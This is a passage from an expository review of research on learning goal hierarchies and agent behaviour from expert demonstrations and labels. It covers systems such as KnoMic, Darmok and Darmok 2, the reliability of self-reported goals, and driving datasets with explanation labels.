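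Van Lent and Laird's next system was KnoMic, short for Knowledge Mimic. The expert again marks the points in a recording where the goal changes. A supervised learning algorithm then learns Soar rules from the marked recording, with the expert's actions and goal changes as the correct answers. Unlike Observo-Soar, KnoMic produces rules that an agent can use to perform the task.

In *Learning Hierarchical Performance Knowledge by Observation* (1999), van Lent and Laird compare three sources of knowledge for an agent: instructions from an expert, experiments in the environment, and observation of the expert at work. They consider observation especially suitable for tasks that have a hierarchy of goals and require realistic behaviour. An agent that experiments may find a winning tactic, but not necessarily the one a pilot would use.

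As well as learning from observation, KnoMic detected many types of error in its learned knowledge and corrected some of them by taking instruction from the expert, according to *AI Seminar*, a notice Klavins (2000) posted for a talk by van Lent. Rosie's teacher later played a similar role with the Tower of Hanoi.

Van Lent and Laird tested KnoMic in simulated air combat and concluded that it could acquire this kind of knowledge more efficiently than the standard process of interviewing an expert and writing rules by hand. The saving depends on how much preparation has already been done, because an engineer still has to design the language that describes the sensors and actions. As the take-off example shows, a well-chosen feature can leave the learner with much less to learn. The Michigan group already had a language for air combat from TacAir-Soar. A group starting on a new task would have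 to create one first, although it would need to do much the same to write the rules by hand.

KnoMic's main technical limit was the form of its rules. Könik and Laird note that it used a simple attribute-value algorithm, which describes each situation as a fixed list of named values. This works for a cockpit, which always has one altitude and one heading, but less well for Quake, where a room may contain no enemies or several.

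With two enemies, the list might have one column for the distance to enemy 1 and another for the distance to enemy 2. From a recording in which the expert retreats from enemy 1, the algorithm could learn "retreat if enemy 1 is within 10 metres". This rule doesn't cover enemy 2, though the expert would have retreated from either. The expert's own rule is closer to "retreat if any enemy is within 10 metres", but no column in the list represents "any enemy".

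Maps cause a similar problem, because the right door depends on how the rooms connect and where the player wants to go. An engineer could add a column called "door on the way to the item", but this would give the learner the answer.

### Könik and Laird: labels that name objects

Könik and Laird tried to remove these limits. They published a first design in 2002, a conference paper in 2004, and a journal article, *Learning Goal Hierarchies from Structured Observations and Expert Annotations*, in 2006.

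Their expert marks intervals of the recording instead of only the moments when goals change. Each label names the objects concerned. For example, an interval labelled goto_door(door3) can fall inside one labelled get_item(item1). The expert selects objects from a map on the screen so that the names in the labels match those in the software's records.

The recording is also richer because it contains links between objects as well as numbers such as the player's position. For example, the reading for "current room" points to a room on a map, which is linked to doors, items and other rooms.

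#### Turning labels into examples

A learner needs positive examples, where a rule should apply, and negative examples, where it should not. Könik and Laird get both from the labels. Take a made-up recording of 50 moments, in which a player fetches an item from the next room and then fights an enemy:

| Moments | Main goal | Subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | get_item(item1) | None yet |
| 2–20 | get_item(item1) | goto_door(door3) |
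| 21–24 | get_item(item1) | go_through_door(door3) |
| 25–30 | get_item(item1) | get_item_in_room |
| 31–50 | attack(enemy1) | Various |

To learn when to start heading for a door, the software uses moment 1 as a positive example, because the player chose goto_door(door3) immediately afterwards. Moments 20 and 24 can serve as negative examples, because the player was still trying to get the item but chose something else next.

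The software needs different examples from the same recording to learn when to stop heading for a door. Moments 2 to 20 are negative examples because the player kept going, and moment 21 is a positive example because the player had stopped. Comparing moments 20 and 21 should suggest that being at the door is what matters.

The software ignores moments 31 to 50 for both purposes. It takes examples for a subgoal only from stretches where the parent goal is active, and the player was not trying to get an item during the fight.

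If the software included the fight, every moment of it would count as the player choosing not to head for a door. The learner would have to account for this, perhaps by adding the condition "and no enemy is attacking". It would need the same condition for going through a door, picking up an item and every other subgoal of get_item. But the fight only explains why the player gave up on the item, which has no bearing on how the player picks doors. Könik and Laird's restriction keeps the condition in the rule for get_item, where the agent needs it only once.

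However, an error in one label can spread. If the player forgets to mark the end of get_item until moment 40, the first ten moments of the fight become examples of how to fetch an item, and they affect the rules for all of get_item's subgoals.

#### The goto_door rule

Könik and Laird's learner uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. It also uses background knowledge, which consists of facts about particular moments in the recording (such as "at moment 10, room 2 contains item 13") and general definitions (such as how to find the shortest path between two rooms).

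Their published example is a Prolog rule for when to start goto_door. Prolog is a programming language based on logic, in which words beginning with a capital letter stand for objects yet to be found. STATE stands for the current moment.

| Line of the rule | In English |
|---|---|
| `precond_gotodoor(STATE, Door)` | Head for Door if all of the following are true |
| `active_get_item(STATE, Item)` | You are currently trying to get Item |
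| `current_room(STATE, CurrentRoom)` | You are in CurrentRoom |
| `shortest_path(STATE, CurrentRoom, Path)` | Path is a shortest path starting from CurrentRoom |
| `destination(STATE, Path, TargetRoom)` | Path leads to TargetRoom |
| `contains_item(STATE, TargetRoom, Item)` | TargetRoom contains Item |
| `pathdoor(STATE, Path, Door)` | Door is the door that Path goes through |

Say the player is in room 1 and wants item 1, which is in room 3. Door 1 leads to room 2 and door 2 leads to room 3. The first two conditions fill in the item and the current room. Prolog then tries a path, perhaps the one to room 2, and checks whether room 2 contains item 1. It doesn't, so Prolog goes back and tries the path to room 3. This time the check succeeds, and the last line gives door 2.

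The rule doesn't refer to any particular room, door or item, so it handles any number of doors and can work on a map the expert never played, provided the agent has that map.

Only the second line of the table depends on the expert's labels. The rest comes from the sensors or the map. Without the label, the recording would show a player in room 1 who sometimes goes to door 1 and sometimes to door 2, with nothing in the room to explain the difference. A learner could only estimate how often the player chooses each door. With the label, it can predict the choice from the item the player wanted.

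However, Könik and Laird gave the learner the definition of a shortest path, along with the predicates for rooms and items. The learner learned which of the available pieces mattered to the decision and how they fitted together. This is an achievement, since most of the many possible combinations are useless, but it is a smaller one than working out how people navigate.

Könik and Laird also distinguish their aim from that of several earlier systems that learned logical rules. One of these, by Klingspor, Morik and Rieger, taught a robot to detect from its position and movements that it was going through a door. Others learned when an action would succeed, or how it would change the world. Könik and Laird wanted to learn when an expert would decide to go through the door, which a robot can't work out just from knowing where the door leads.

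#### How they tested it

In 2002, Progol, an existing inductive logic programming system, produced the goto_door rule from randomly generated examples. Könik and Laird planned to convert learned rules into Soar rules, connect them to the game and begin experiments with recordings of real experts.

The 2006 article used artificially created examples and recordings of AI agents, and judged the learned rules by comparing them with hand-coded ones. This is a sound way to check a learning method. When a program produced the behaviour, researchers can check its code to see why it acted, so they know what a correct answer looks like. They can't inspect a human Quake player's reasons in this way.

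It also removes most of what makes people difficult to learn from. A program consults its rules at every step and can record its current goal the moment that goal changes. When the learner recovers rules similar to hand-coded ones, the labels and examples must contain enough information to reconstruct such a decision procedure. This doesn't show that human experts decide by such a procedure, or that they could label it accurately.

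#### Drawing the behaviour instead of recording it

A later variant of the approach does not require a recorded performance. The expert and the agent program build abstract scenarios together on a diagram, where the expert shows what should happen and the agent shows what it has learned so far. The same kind of relational learner then uses the scenarios, the expert's annotations and background knowledge to produce logical rules for an improved agent.

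Having experts draw and label examples themselves suits rare or dangerous situations, since an expert can draw an ambush without waiting for one. The expert also has time to think about the labels, and the examples are cleaner than those from observation. But a drawing shows what the expert believes they would do, which may differ from what they do under pressure, so the method loses some of the advantage that observation has over interviews.

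Laird later explored instruction as another way to supply goals. In *Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction*, Mohan and Laird had a robotic agent learn goal definitions and task structure by combining a teacher's instructions with its own exploration. It could then apply what it learned to tasks with a similar structure.

### Would this work with people?

People can label their own goals. Wallace, citing van Lent and Laird's 1999 paper, suggests that experts either say their goals aloud as they work or add them immediately afterwards. A computer agent can write its goals to a file. Wallace treats the resulting recordings as having the same form, a sequence of situations, goals and actions, but they are unlikely to be equally accurate.

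Timing is the clearest problem, and van Lent and Laird recognised it in 1998. People take time to react, and the delay varies between people. They also anticipate events. A pilot may begin a turn before reaching the waypoint, so the event that explains the turn happens after the turn has begun.

Either error would seriously disrupt learning in Observo-Soar, which looks for the cause of a goal change in whatever changed last. If the sensors update ten times a second and the pilot announces a new goal half a second late, five updates separate the cause from the announcement, and the program will probably attribute the goal change to one of those. Van Lent and Laird said a later version would need to allow for such delays, but they had not tested one.

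Labelling a goal late should matter less for Könik and Laird's goto_door rule than for quick decisions such as dodging a shot. A player who labels the goto_door goal a second late is probably still in the same room, wanting the same item, so all the rule's conditions are still true. When a player dodges a shot, the situation that prompted the decision may be gone before the player says anything.

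People are also less consistent than programs. Wallace points out that an expert may perform the same task differently on different occasions, which is one reason it is hard to judge whether an agent behaves like its expert. These learners need several examples of a task, and more if the task is complicated. Inconsistency further increases the number of examples that experts must record and label.

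There is some evidence that software can learn realistic behaviour from recordings of people. In *Evolving Models From Observed Human Performance*, Fernlund (2004) recorded five people in a driving simulator and built an agent from each person's recordings. The method combined a framework for organising tactical behaviour by context with genetic programming, which improves programs through repeated variation and selection. The agents generalised from the recordings, reproduced some of each driver's habits, and performed at least as well as agents built by hand by an engineer. These results make it more plausible that the Michigan methods could work with human recordings, but the study did not test how well people label their own goals.

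Goal labels can also help find mistakes in agents, which doesn't require the software to learn the task. Wallace and Laird (2003), an earlier paper on behaviour bounding, did this by comparing agents with experts. Wallace's 2009 article describes a simple version of the comparison, in which each performance is written as a sequence of symbols. The method finds the human sequence most like the agent's and counts the insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one into the other. Each of these differences is a possible error for a developer to check.

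Because the sequence includes goals, the comparison can catch an agent that takes the right action for the wrong reason. But in long tasks, an expert's recordings can cover only a tiny fraction of the acceptable sequences, since ten symbols can form 10²⁰ different sequences of length 20. Behaviour bounding therefore builds a more compact, hierarchical description of the expert's behaviour and compares the agent with that. Wallace and Laird found that it identified problems in certain types of agent better than two simpler methods did.

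Labels can be less accurate for this kind of comparison than for learning. If an expert marks a goal a second late, the order of goals usually stays the same, and if the comparison does raise a false alarm, a developer can dismiss it. But if a learning agent builds the error into a rule, the developer can't catch it unless someone inspects the rule.

Wallace wrote in 2009 that alternatives to interviewing experts, such as KnoMic, had mostly not come into widespread use, and that building complex agents was still slow and difficult.

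## What a goal label says about motivation

A goal label gives one reason for an action, but a person usually has several. The labelled recordings that Darmok learned from show how much of a player's motivation a label can record. Darmok is a program that researchers at Georgia Tech developed between 2007 and 2010. It learned to play Wargus, an open-source version of the strategy game *Warcraft II*, in which players gather gold, wood and oil, construct buildings, train troops and try to destroy their opponents.

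### One farm, two goals

Darmok learned from games that a person had played and then labelled, action by action. Ontañón, Mishra and colleagues (2010), in *On-Line Case-Based Planning*, print the start of one recording. Without the opponent's moves, it reads:

| Game cycle | Action | Player's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 137 | Unit 5 builds a farm at (4, 22) | SetupResourceInfrastructure(0, 5, 2) and WinGame(0) |
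| 798 | Unit 3 trains a peasant | The same two |
| 897 | Unit 5 gathers a resource | The same two |
| 1,126 | Unit 11 builds a farm at (6, 22) | The same two |

The 0 in each label stands for player 0. The 5 and the 2 mean that the player wanted at least five peasants and two farms.

Darmok groups the actions that share a label into a behaviour, which is a stored plan for reaching that goal. These four actions therefore become part of a plan for setting up resources. Darmok then works out how the goals fit together, using three rules:

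- If about 90% of the actions for one goal come before the first action for another, the player pursued the two goals in sequence.
- If every action for goal A also has the label for goal B, and B has other actions too, A is a subgoal of B.
- Otherwise, the player pursued the two goals in parallel.

Every resource action in the recording is also labelled as part of winning, and winning takes other actions too, such as attacks, so setting up resources is a subgoal of winning. Suppose the player performs ten resource actions and also builds an army. If nine of the ten come before the first army action, Darmok puts the resource and army goals in sequence, and if only six do, it treats them as parallel. The rule doesn't require all ten because people often start a new goal before finishing the last one.

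In *Authoring Behaviors for Games using Learning from Demonstration*, Mehta, Ontañón and colleagues describe a simpler rule for subgoals, based only on time. If the player pursues one goal during another, the first counts as a subgoal of the second. This can go wrong when something interrupts the player. Suppose an enemy soldier wanders into the base while the player is setting up resources, and the player kills it. The time rule would make the killing a subgoal of setting up resources, and Darmok would learn that killing a soldier is part of building an economy. The shared-label rule treats the two goals as parallel unless the player also labelled the killing as resource work.

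Labels also reduce the number of games a person has to play. Virmani, Kanetkar and colleagues (2008) write in *An Intelligent IDE for Behavior Authoring in Real-Time Strategy Games* that labels make it possible to learn behaviours from a single demonstration, where ordinary machine learning would need many.

Ontañón and colleagues describe their labelling scheme as the same as Könik and Laird's. Könik and Laird's software turns the labels into general rules, while Ontañón and colleagues' own system, Darmok, stores the player's sequence of actions and adapts it during a later game. Ontañón and colleagues cite the earlier system as related work, so they knew of it by 2010, but the citation isn't evidence that they took the scheme from it.

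### Why ask the player?

Darmok's designers used labels partly to avoid plan recognition, which they considered complex. Mehta and colleagues also favour human labelling even if software could do it, because a player may achieve something by accident, in a way they never meant to demonstrate.

For example, a player might send soldiers to guard a gold mine, and the soldiers might destroy an enemy tower on the way. Software that labels a recording by its outcomes could store the soldiers' route as a way to destroy towers. The player knows the tower was a side effect and can leave it unlabelled.

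Whether the accident matters depends on what the system is for. Mehta and colleagues wanted to help game designers create characters that behave as the designers intend, and for this purpose learning from the accident is a mistake. But they accept that it is useful to a system meant to learn the game by itself, since a way of destroying towers works even if it was found by accident. Automatic labelling suits that kind of system, and the group's later program, Darmok 2, did not use human labels.

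This is a good reason to ask the player whenever the aim is to learn what the player wanted. Human labels also help when a plan fails. If the soldiers set out to destroy the tower and die on the way, the outcome does not show the goal, but the player can still label it.

### What the label leaves out

The player has to choose labels from a fixed list, so the list limits which motives a recording can contain. Wargus players sometimes use farms as walls to block an enemy. Such a farm has little to do with food, and a learner that copies it should take its location into account. But if the list has no goal for blocking, the player has to pick the closest label or none.

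Even a correct label leaves out much of the reason for an action. The player may have built the farm at cycle 137 because food was about to run out. They may also have considered training a soldier instead, or been keeping some gold back for a barracks. The label records none of this. It sets a target of two farms but doesn't show how much the player wanted the second one, or whether it was worth losing a peasant for.

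The label also doesn't explain why the farm is at (4, 22). On a new map, Darmok looks for the place whose surrounding seven-by-seven block of squares looks most like the original. Ontañón and colleagues found this accurate enough on similar maps. They point out, however, that a player may put a tower at a choke point, a narrow place that enemies have to pass through. To copy that decision well, Darmok would need to find another choke point that served the same purpose.

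Their results suggest that some of these omissions hurt performance. The researchers recorded ten demonstrations with various strategies and tested Darmok against the game's built-in opponent on 12 maps. Darmok won 42% of its games after learning from all ten demonstrations, and 67% after learning from three that the researchers picked, expecting them to work well together.

Darmok did worse with more demonstrations because it often couldn't tell which strategy suited which map. On most maps, a wall of trees separates the two sides. A player might build catapults to fire over the trees, but a gap in the wall calls for a different strategy. Darmok recorded 35 facts about each situation, including the percentage of the map covered by trees, but not whether there was a path between the two bases. Ontañón and colleagues thought adding this fact would greatly improve Darmok's play.

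The researchers considered asking experts which map features influenced their strategy, how their goals were related, and when they would consider a plan to have failed. A player could then have told Darmok, for example, that they chose catapults because trees blocked the way. The researchers left these questions out to keep the work short. Labelling a game took about 10 minutes, on top of the 10 to 15 minutes it took to play. The missing reasons were probably not the only problem, because the researchers had also switched off Darmok's ability to learn from its own results, which might have helped it choose.

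#### What players say when they explain themselves

Players do offer this missing information when they have someone to explain the game to. Metoyer, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining How to Play Real-Time Strategy Games*, paired five experienced players with five novices. Each experienced player played two games of Wargus while explaining aloud, and the novice could ask questions. The researchers split the conversations into short statements and sorted them by type:

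| Type of statement | Example | Share of all statements | Share of statements straight after a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | "farms supply food" | 34.6% | 44.9% |
| Instruction | "Build a farm" | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Dependency or constraint | "building archers requires wood" | 11.7% | 13.1% |
| Goal | "Block them from reaching your ranged units" | 7.9% | 1.9% |

Goals were a small part of what the players said, and an even smaller part of what followed a novice's question. The players mostly explained how the game works and what limits a player's choices, which a goal label doesn't cover. For example, "Farms supply food" would explain the farm at cycle 137 better than either of its labels.

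A low share of goal statements doesn't mean that goals were unimportant to the players. Some goals, such as winning, are too obvious to mention. The players could also summarise their strategies clearly in a questionnaire afterwards. There were only five players, so the percentages could easily differ in another group, and Metoyer and colleagues found that some players preferred to talk about goals while others preferred detailed instructions.

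A longer form might collect more of the motivation, but people find long forms difficult. Mehta, Lacey and colleagues tested one in *Creating Behavior Authoring Environment for Everyday Users* with people who were inventing stories. For each of a character's goals, the form asked what activated it, how the character could tell that it was going well or badly, and what counted as success or failure. Two people tested an early version with open-ended answers. They were unsure how much detail to give, found the work tedious and ran out of time. Fourteen others used a version with short answer spaces and worked examples and did much better, though some described three levels of detail and others five. Describing an invented character is easier in one respect than labelling a recording, because the writer decides what the character was thinking and can't be wrong about it.

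### Do experts know what prompted them?

An expert labelling a real performance can be wrong, especially about what triggered an action. For *Learning to Fly*, Sammut and colleagues would ideally have paired each of the pilots' control movements with whatever prompted it, but Bain and Sammut later conceded that there is no way to know what that was. Pilots take at least a second to respond to something sudden, and at other times they act in anticipation.

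The simulator's allowance for reaction time widens the gap between the logged reading and the one the pilot has in mind when the pilot anticipates. Suppose the simulator logs the readings from one second before each action, and the aircraft is climbing at 50 feet per second. A pilot who wants to level off at 2,000 feet pushes the stick forward early, at 1,950 feet. The log pairs this action with a height of 1,900 feet, although the pilot was thinking about 2,000.

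Delays also make it harder to judge a learner. Van Lent and Laird point out that Observo-Soar's error detector would have to allow for them. Otherwise, it would treat a learned rule as wrong for responding immediately.

A goal label is less sensitive to timing than a trigger. "Level off at 2,000 feet" correctly describes the pilot's goal whether the aircraft is at 1,900, 1,950 or 2,000 feet. Labels should therefore identify experts' goals more reliably than they identify what prompted the experts to act.

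#### The dispute over self-reports

Researchers could ask the pilot what prompted the action, but psychologists have long disagreed about whether people can answer such questions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People are sometimes unaware of something that influenced them, of their own response, or of the link between the two. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour using general ideas about what would plausibly cause it.

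If this is right, a Wargus player who built a farm might say "I was running out of food" because that is a sensible reason to build a farm. The player would say it whether or not a food warning had prompted the decision. An onlooker who knew the game could give the same explanation.

Ericsson and Simon defended verbal reports in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), arguing that people can accurately report the information they are attending to while they work on a task. Reports become unreliable when people are asked about something they never attended to, or when they have to reconstruct the information later. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* treats Nisbett and Wilson as typical of one extreme in this debate and Ericsson and Simon as typical of the other. Nisbett and Wilson thought the evidence against introspective reports was strong enough to justify ignoring any argument based on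 them. By 1984, Ericsson and Simon were calling such reports "a rich source of data".

Critics of Nisbett and Wilson also reanalysed one of the experiments behind their case and found that the participants did have access to their mental processes. They suggested studying when people have such access instead of whether they have it, and that question is more useful for goal labelling too. A player who spends several minutes building up resources is probably aware of doing so, and both sides of the dispute accept that a label for that goal could be correct. The same player may not know why a particular farm came before a particular peasant.

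By Ericsson and Simon's standard, Darmok's labels are weaker evidence than a running commentary because players added them after the game. The labelling tool showed a small screenshot beside each action to help players remember, but a game can contain hundreds of actions. Labelling 300 actions in 10 minutes would leave two seconds for each, so players probably labelled whole stretches at once. They also knew who had won by then, which may have made a muddled game look more purposeful.

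The researchers measured how often Darmok won, so its results don't show how accurate its labels were. The players were members of the research team, who knew the list of goals and how the software would use them. Outside experts might find the labelling harder.

In the study by Metoyer and colleagues, three researchers sorted the players' statements into types and agreed 83% of the time. Their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. The types are therefore fairly clear, but agreement that a statement was about a goal doesn't show that the player really had that goal.

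### Labelling other people's driving

Driving researchers have built much larger collections of human labels, with more detail about motivation. Most of these labels come from people who watched a recording, not from the driver. *Toward Driving Scene Understanding* (Ramanishka, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents the Honda Research Institute Driving Dataset. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) presents BDD-X, a dataset for training software that explains its own driving.

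| | Honda dataset | BDD-X |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 104 hours, in 137 trips averaging 45 minutes | Over 77 hours, in 6,984 videos of about 40 seconds |
| Labels | Four layers: goal, stimulus, cause and attention | Over 26,000 written descriptions of an action, each with a reason |
| Annotators | Experienced outside annotators | Online workers who knew US driving rules and had passed a test |
| Procedure | Two people label each trip separately, a third merges their labels, and an in-house expert reviews the result | A worker imagines being a driving instructor and writes what the driver is doing and why, in separate boxes |
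| Agreement check | 98% on labels, over 10 trips | 998 videos, each labelled by two workers |

#### The Honda dataset's four layers

The Honda scheme can represent a driver who wants to turn left but has to stop for a queue. The goal is "left turn", the stimulus-driven action is "stop", and the cause is "congestion". The attention layer marks road users the driver may be watching, such as a pedestrian near the lane. With only a goal label, the stop would look like a step in turning left, and a learner might conclude that drivers should stop before turning even on an empty road. The cause label records what triggered the stop, which Darmok's labels leave out.

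However, the goals in this dataset are manoeuvres, such as turning, merging and changing lanes, which an observer can often recognise without knowing what the driver wants. Ramanishka and colleagues trained a model to detect them from the car's speed, pedals and steering, without camera images. It scored 74 out of 100 for right turns, where random guessing would score about 2. The label "right turn" therefore mostly describes what the car did, and it is the same whether the driver is heading for a hospital or has taken a wrong turning.

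Later researchers have nevertheless used these labels as intentions. *DROID* (2021), a study on identifying the objects that make drivers change their behaviour, divides the recordings into 20-frame clips and takes the goal label on each clip's last frame as the driver's intention.

The 98% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two people can easily agree that a car turned left. The figure also compares the annotator who merged the labels with the in-house expert, and both followed the same procedure. Ramanishka and colleagues didn't assess agreement on when each behaviour began and ended, which they considered subjective. A learner that relies on when the driver adopted a goal would depend on those times.

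#### Written reasons in BDD-X

BDD-X lets annotators write free text instead of choosing from a fixed list. A worker might write "The car is moving into the left lane" in one box and "because the school bus in front of it is stopping" in the other. Kim and colleagues found that separate boxes helped workers understand the task. The format allows triggers, constraints and traffic rules, and workers used a larger vocabulary for reasons (1,668 words) than for actions (906).

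Free text makes agreement harder to measure. Kim and colleagues checked it in several ways:

- **Number of actions.** In 72% of videos, the two workers' counts differed by less than three. This is a loose standard, since a typical video contains only three or four actions.
- **Timing.** The average overlap between the workers' time intervals was 0.63. This is the time that both intervals cover divided by the time that either covers, so intervals of 0 to 10 seconds and 2 to 12 seconds would score 8/12, or 0.67.
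- **Wording.** Where the intervals overlapped by more than half, the researchers used CIDEr, a score for shared wording that gives more weight to distinctive phrases. The workers' reasons scored 97, compared with 28 for randomly paired reasons. Their descriptions of the action scored 143, compared with 39.

The most informative check used 165 clips where both workers had described the action in identical words, such as "the car slows down". Their reasons for the action scored 201, compared with 137 when the researchers substituted a reason from another video with the same description. The workers were therefore responding to the particular scene, not just giving a stock reason for the action.

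Annotators could agree on a reason that the driver didn't have. Kim and colleagues call the explanations "post-hoc rationalizations" because observers write them. They argue that the visible evidence usually makes the cause clear, as when a driver turns right at a sign that requires it, and that getting drivers to justify every action would be difficult. This is reasonable for red lights and stopped buses, but less so for a driver collecting a passenger at the kerb. An annotator could write "because someone is waiting there", but couldn't know that the passenger has a train to catch.

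Researchers still use BDD-X widely. *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of the language in driving explanations, describes it as a benchmark and uses it as a realistic stand-in for the commentary a driver might give.

#### Getting closer to the driver

Observers may also notice different things from the driver. *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (2017) compares the eye movements of people driving with those of people watching driving videos in a laboratory. The drivers' gaze covered significantly fewer objects relevant to driving. This may be partly because the laboratory data combined several viewers, while each drive had only one driver. But the difference is still a reason to be careful with labels like those in Honda's attention layer, since an annotator may mark a pedestrian the driver never saw.

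Eye tracking can provide some of this information directly. In *CoCAtt*, Wijayaratne, Shen and Sriram (2021) recorded where drivers looked and labelled every frame with the driver's intention and whether the driver was distracted. Including these two labels improved predictions of where the driver would look, so the labels contain information about the driver's state of mind. Gaze is only a clue to motivation, though, because a driver can look at a pedestrian without changing speed for them.

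Drivers can also explain their actions while driving. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) uses recordings with spoken commentary from the driver. Annotators used the commentary and their own judgement to mark how much each road user had influenced the driver's action. The commentary comes closer to meeting Ericsson and Simon's conditions for a reliable report because the driver speaks during the task. But the collection has only 491 sequences, most of them about three seconds long. That is roughly 25 minutes of driving, compared with 77 hours in BDD-X.

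## Extracting goals from recordings without labels

Labels and commentary take an expert's time, so several research groups tried to get goals from recordings with fewer labels or none. Their systems needed other information, such as a list of possible goals or a description of what each action does, which an engineer usually had to write. This can still save work overall, because an engineer writes this information once for each game, while an expert has to label every recording.

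### The goal matrix in Darmok 2

*Learning from Human Demonstrations for Real-Time Case-Based Planning*, by Ontañón, Bonnette and colleagues, presented Darmok 2 in 2009, which, unlike the first Darmok, did not need players' labels. Darmok 2 takes as input a recording of a game, the player to learn from, and a list of goals. Each goal is a test that the program can run on the state of the game, such as "wood is above 300". Each entry in the recording holds the time, the full state of the game and any actions the players started.

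The program first runs every test on every entry and stores the results in a grid called the goal matrix. The paper's example has 12 entries and five goals:

| Entry | Player's action | Goals that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harvest at (0, 16) | None |
| 2 | Train a peasant | None |
| 3 | Harvest at (17, 23) | None |
| 4 | Train a peasant | None |
| 5 | Build a lumber mill | None |
| 6 | Build a barracks | g4 |
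| 7 | Train an archer | g3, g4 |
| 8 | Build a tower | g2, g3, g4 |
| 9 | Train an archer | g2, g3, g4, g5 |
| 10 | Attack enemy unit 1 | g2, g3, g4, g5 |
| 11 | Attack enemy unit 2 | g2, g3, g4, g5 |
| 12 | None | All five |

Ontañón and colleagues don't name the five goals, but the point at which each becomes true suggests what it could be. Goal g4 becomes true at entry 6, just after the player builds a lumber mill, so it could be having a lumber mill. Similarly, g3 could be having a barracks, g2 having an archer, g5 having a tower, and g1 destroying the enemy units.

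Darmok 2 then looks for each moment when a goal changes from false to true. It takes everything the player did while the goal was false and treats those actions as a plan for the goal. The plan for g3 is therefore actions 1 to 6, and the plan for g1 is actions 1 to 11. (The paper's prose also includes the action at the moment the goal came true, but its formal rule leaves that action out. The rule makes more sense, since training an archer at entry 7 can't be what made g3 true at entry 7.)

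A player can also stop meeting a goal and later meet it again. For example, "wood is above 300" might be true until entry 4, false from entries 5 to 7 because the player has spent the wood, and true again at entry 8. The program treats actions 5 to 7 as a plan for getting wood.

#### Pruning and subgoals

These first plans contain too much because they include everything the player did beforehand. If g5 is the tower, its plan includes the archer from entry 7, which may have nothing to do with towers.

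To remove such actions, Darmok 2 relies on an engineer to describe in advance each action's preconditions (what must be true before it can start) and postconditions (what may be true afterwards). The program links two actions when a postcondition of the earlier one matches a precondition of the later one. For example, it links building a barracks to training an archer, because training an archer requires a barracks. The program then finds the actions that directly produce the goal, keeps those and everything they depend on, and deletes the rest. Training an archer stays in the plan for building a tower only if the tower depends, directly or indirectly, on having an archer.

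Finally, if every action in one plan also appears in a second plan, the program replaces those actions in the second plan with a single subgoal. In the example, the plan for g2 consists of the first seven actions, all of which are also in the plan for g1. The plan for g1 therefore shrinks from 11 steps to five: achieve g2, build the tower, train the second archer and make the two attacks. In a later game, Darmok 2 can achieve g2 with a plan from another recording, which it couldn't do if it had stored the 11 actions as one block.

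The first Darmok made a similar comparison using the player's labels, whereas Darmok 2 compares sets of actions it has worked out itself. It tries the largest plans first when making replacements, and Ontañón and colleagues acknowledge that a different order would produce different plans. The hierarchy is therefore a convenient way to organise the actions, but it may not match how the player thought about the game.

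Darmok 2 stores each plan with the starting game state and a score for how well the plan worked. The score ranges from 0 to 1, but plans from the goal matrix always get 1 because the program only finds a plan when a goal comes true. It therefore learns nothing from a failed attack, which a player labelling the recording could have marked.

#### How well it played

Ontañón and colleagues tested Darmok 2 on three games they had written for the purpose, giving it only one or two demonstrations in each experiment. The system played against people and programs written by group members.

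| Game | What the player does | Darmok 2's standard of play |
|---|---|---|
| Towers | Places towers to stop attackers | Human level, and better than people in some scenarios |
| S2 | Gathers resources and builds an army, as in *Warcraft II* | Slightly below human level |
| BattleCity | Controls one tank in a fast action game | Poor |

The paper describes this as an initial evaluation and gives no win rates, so the results are hard to compare with the first Darmok's. The poor result in BattleCity is unsurprising, since Darmok 2 chooses plans and the game mostly rewards quick reactions.

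Ontañón and colleagues also found signs that performance depended on the quality of the list of goals. For BattleCity, the list included "get in line with the enemy base". Writing that goal requires knowing a good deal about how to attack a base with a tank, so the list contains some of the knowledge that a player would otherwise put into labels.

#### What the list costs

Card and Miranda (2012), in *Learning from Demonstration in a Game Environment*, adapted Darmok 2 to the commercial strategy game *StarCraft* as an undergraduate project. Before Darmok 2 could learn anything, they had to describe the game's actions and more than 100 types of unit, and write functions to check the state of the game. This work was one of the most time-consuming parts of the project. For a single action, such as attacking a unit, Darmok 2 needed separate tests for whether the action could start, had succeeded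 or had failed, and for when to stop waiting for it to become possible.

Some tests took information directly from the running game and had to be rewritten, because Darmok 2 runs its tests on the recording afterwards and can only use what the recording contains. This limits which goals it can find. For example, a test for "the enemy is about to attack" is no use if the recording doesn't show the enemy's movements.

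The goals were simple. Most had the form "have a unit of this type", which was enough for Darmok 2 to learn which buildings each unit required.

The expert was a program that always used a "Zerg rush", an early attack with large numbers of cheap units. Darmok 2 learned to gather resources, construct the right buildings, train the same units and attack with them. In early tests, the expert started in the same corner of the map in every recording, and the agent nearly always tried to use the base in that corner, even when it started in the opposite one. Using recordings from both corners mostly solved this.

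The agent was too slow for real matches. It took between 10 and 105 seconds to choose a location, because the *StarCraft* map had 512 by 384 squares, 12 times as many as the largest map in the original test games. When Card and Miranda paused the game to give it enough time to choose, it sometimes beat the built-in opponent. They concluded that the move to *StarCraft* had harmed how Darmok 2 carried out its plans but not how it learned them. That seems right for this test, but the goals of a program that repeats one simple strategy are easy to infer, and a person who scouts, bluffs and changes plans would be harder to learn from.

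### Reasoning backwards from the goal

Darmok 2 starts by detecting which conditions became true. At Stanford, Salomaki, Choi and colleagues described a program that instead starts from the goal and works out why each action was necessary (*Learning Teleoreactive Logic Programs by Observation*, 2005). They gave the program the expert's goal, the starting state, the list of actions the expert took, a model of each basic action and definitions of useful concepts.

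Their example uses three toy blocks, with C on top of B and B on top of A. The goal is to have nothing on top of A. The expert takes three actions:

1. Lift C off B.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Lift B off A.

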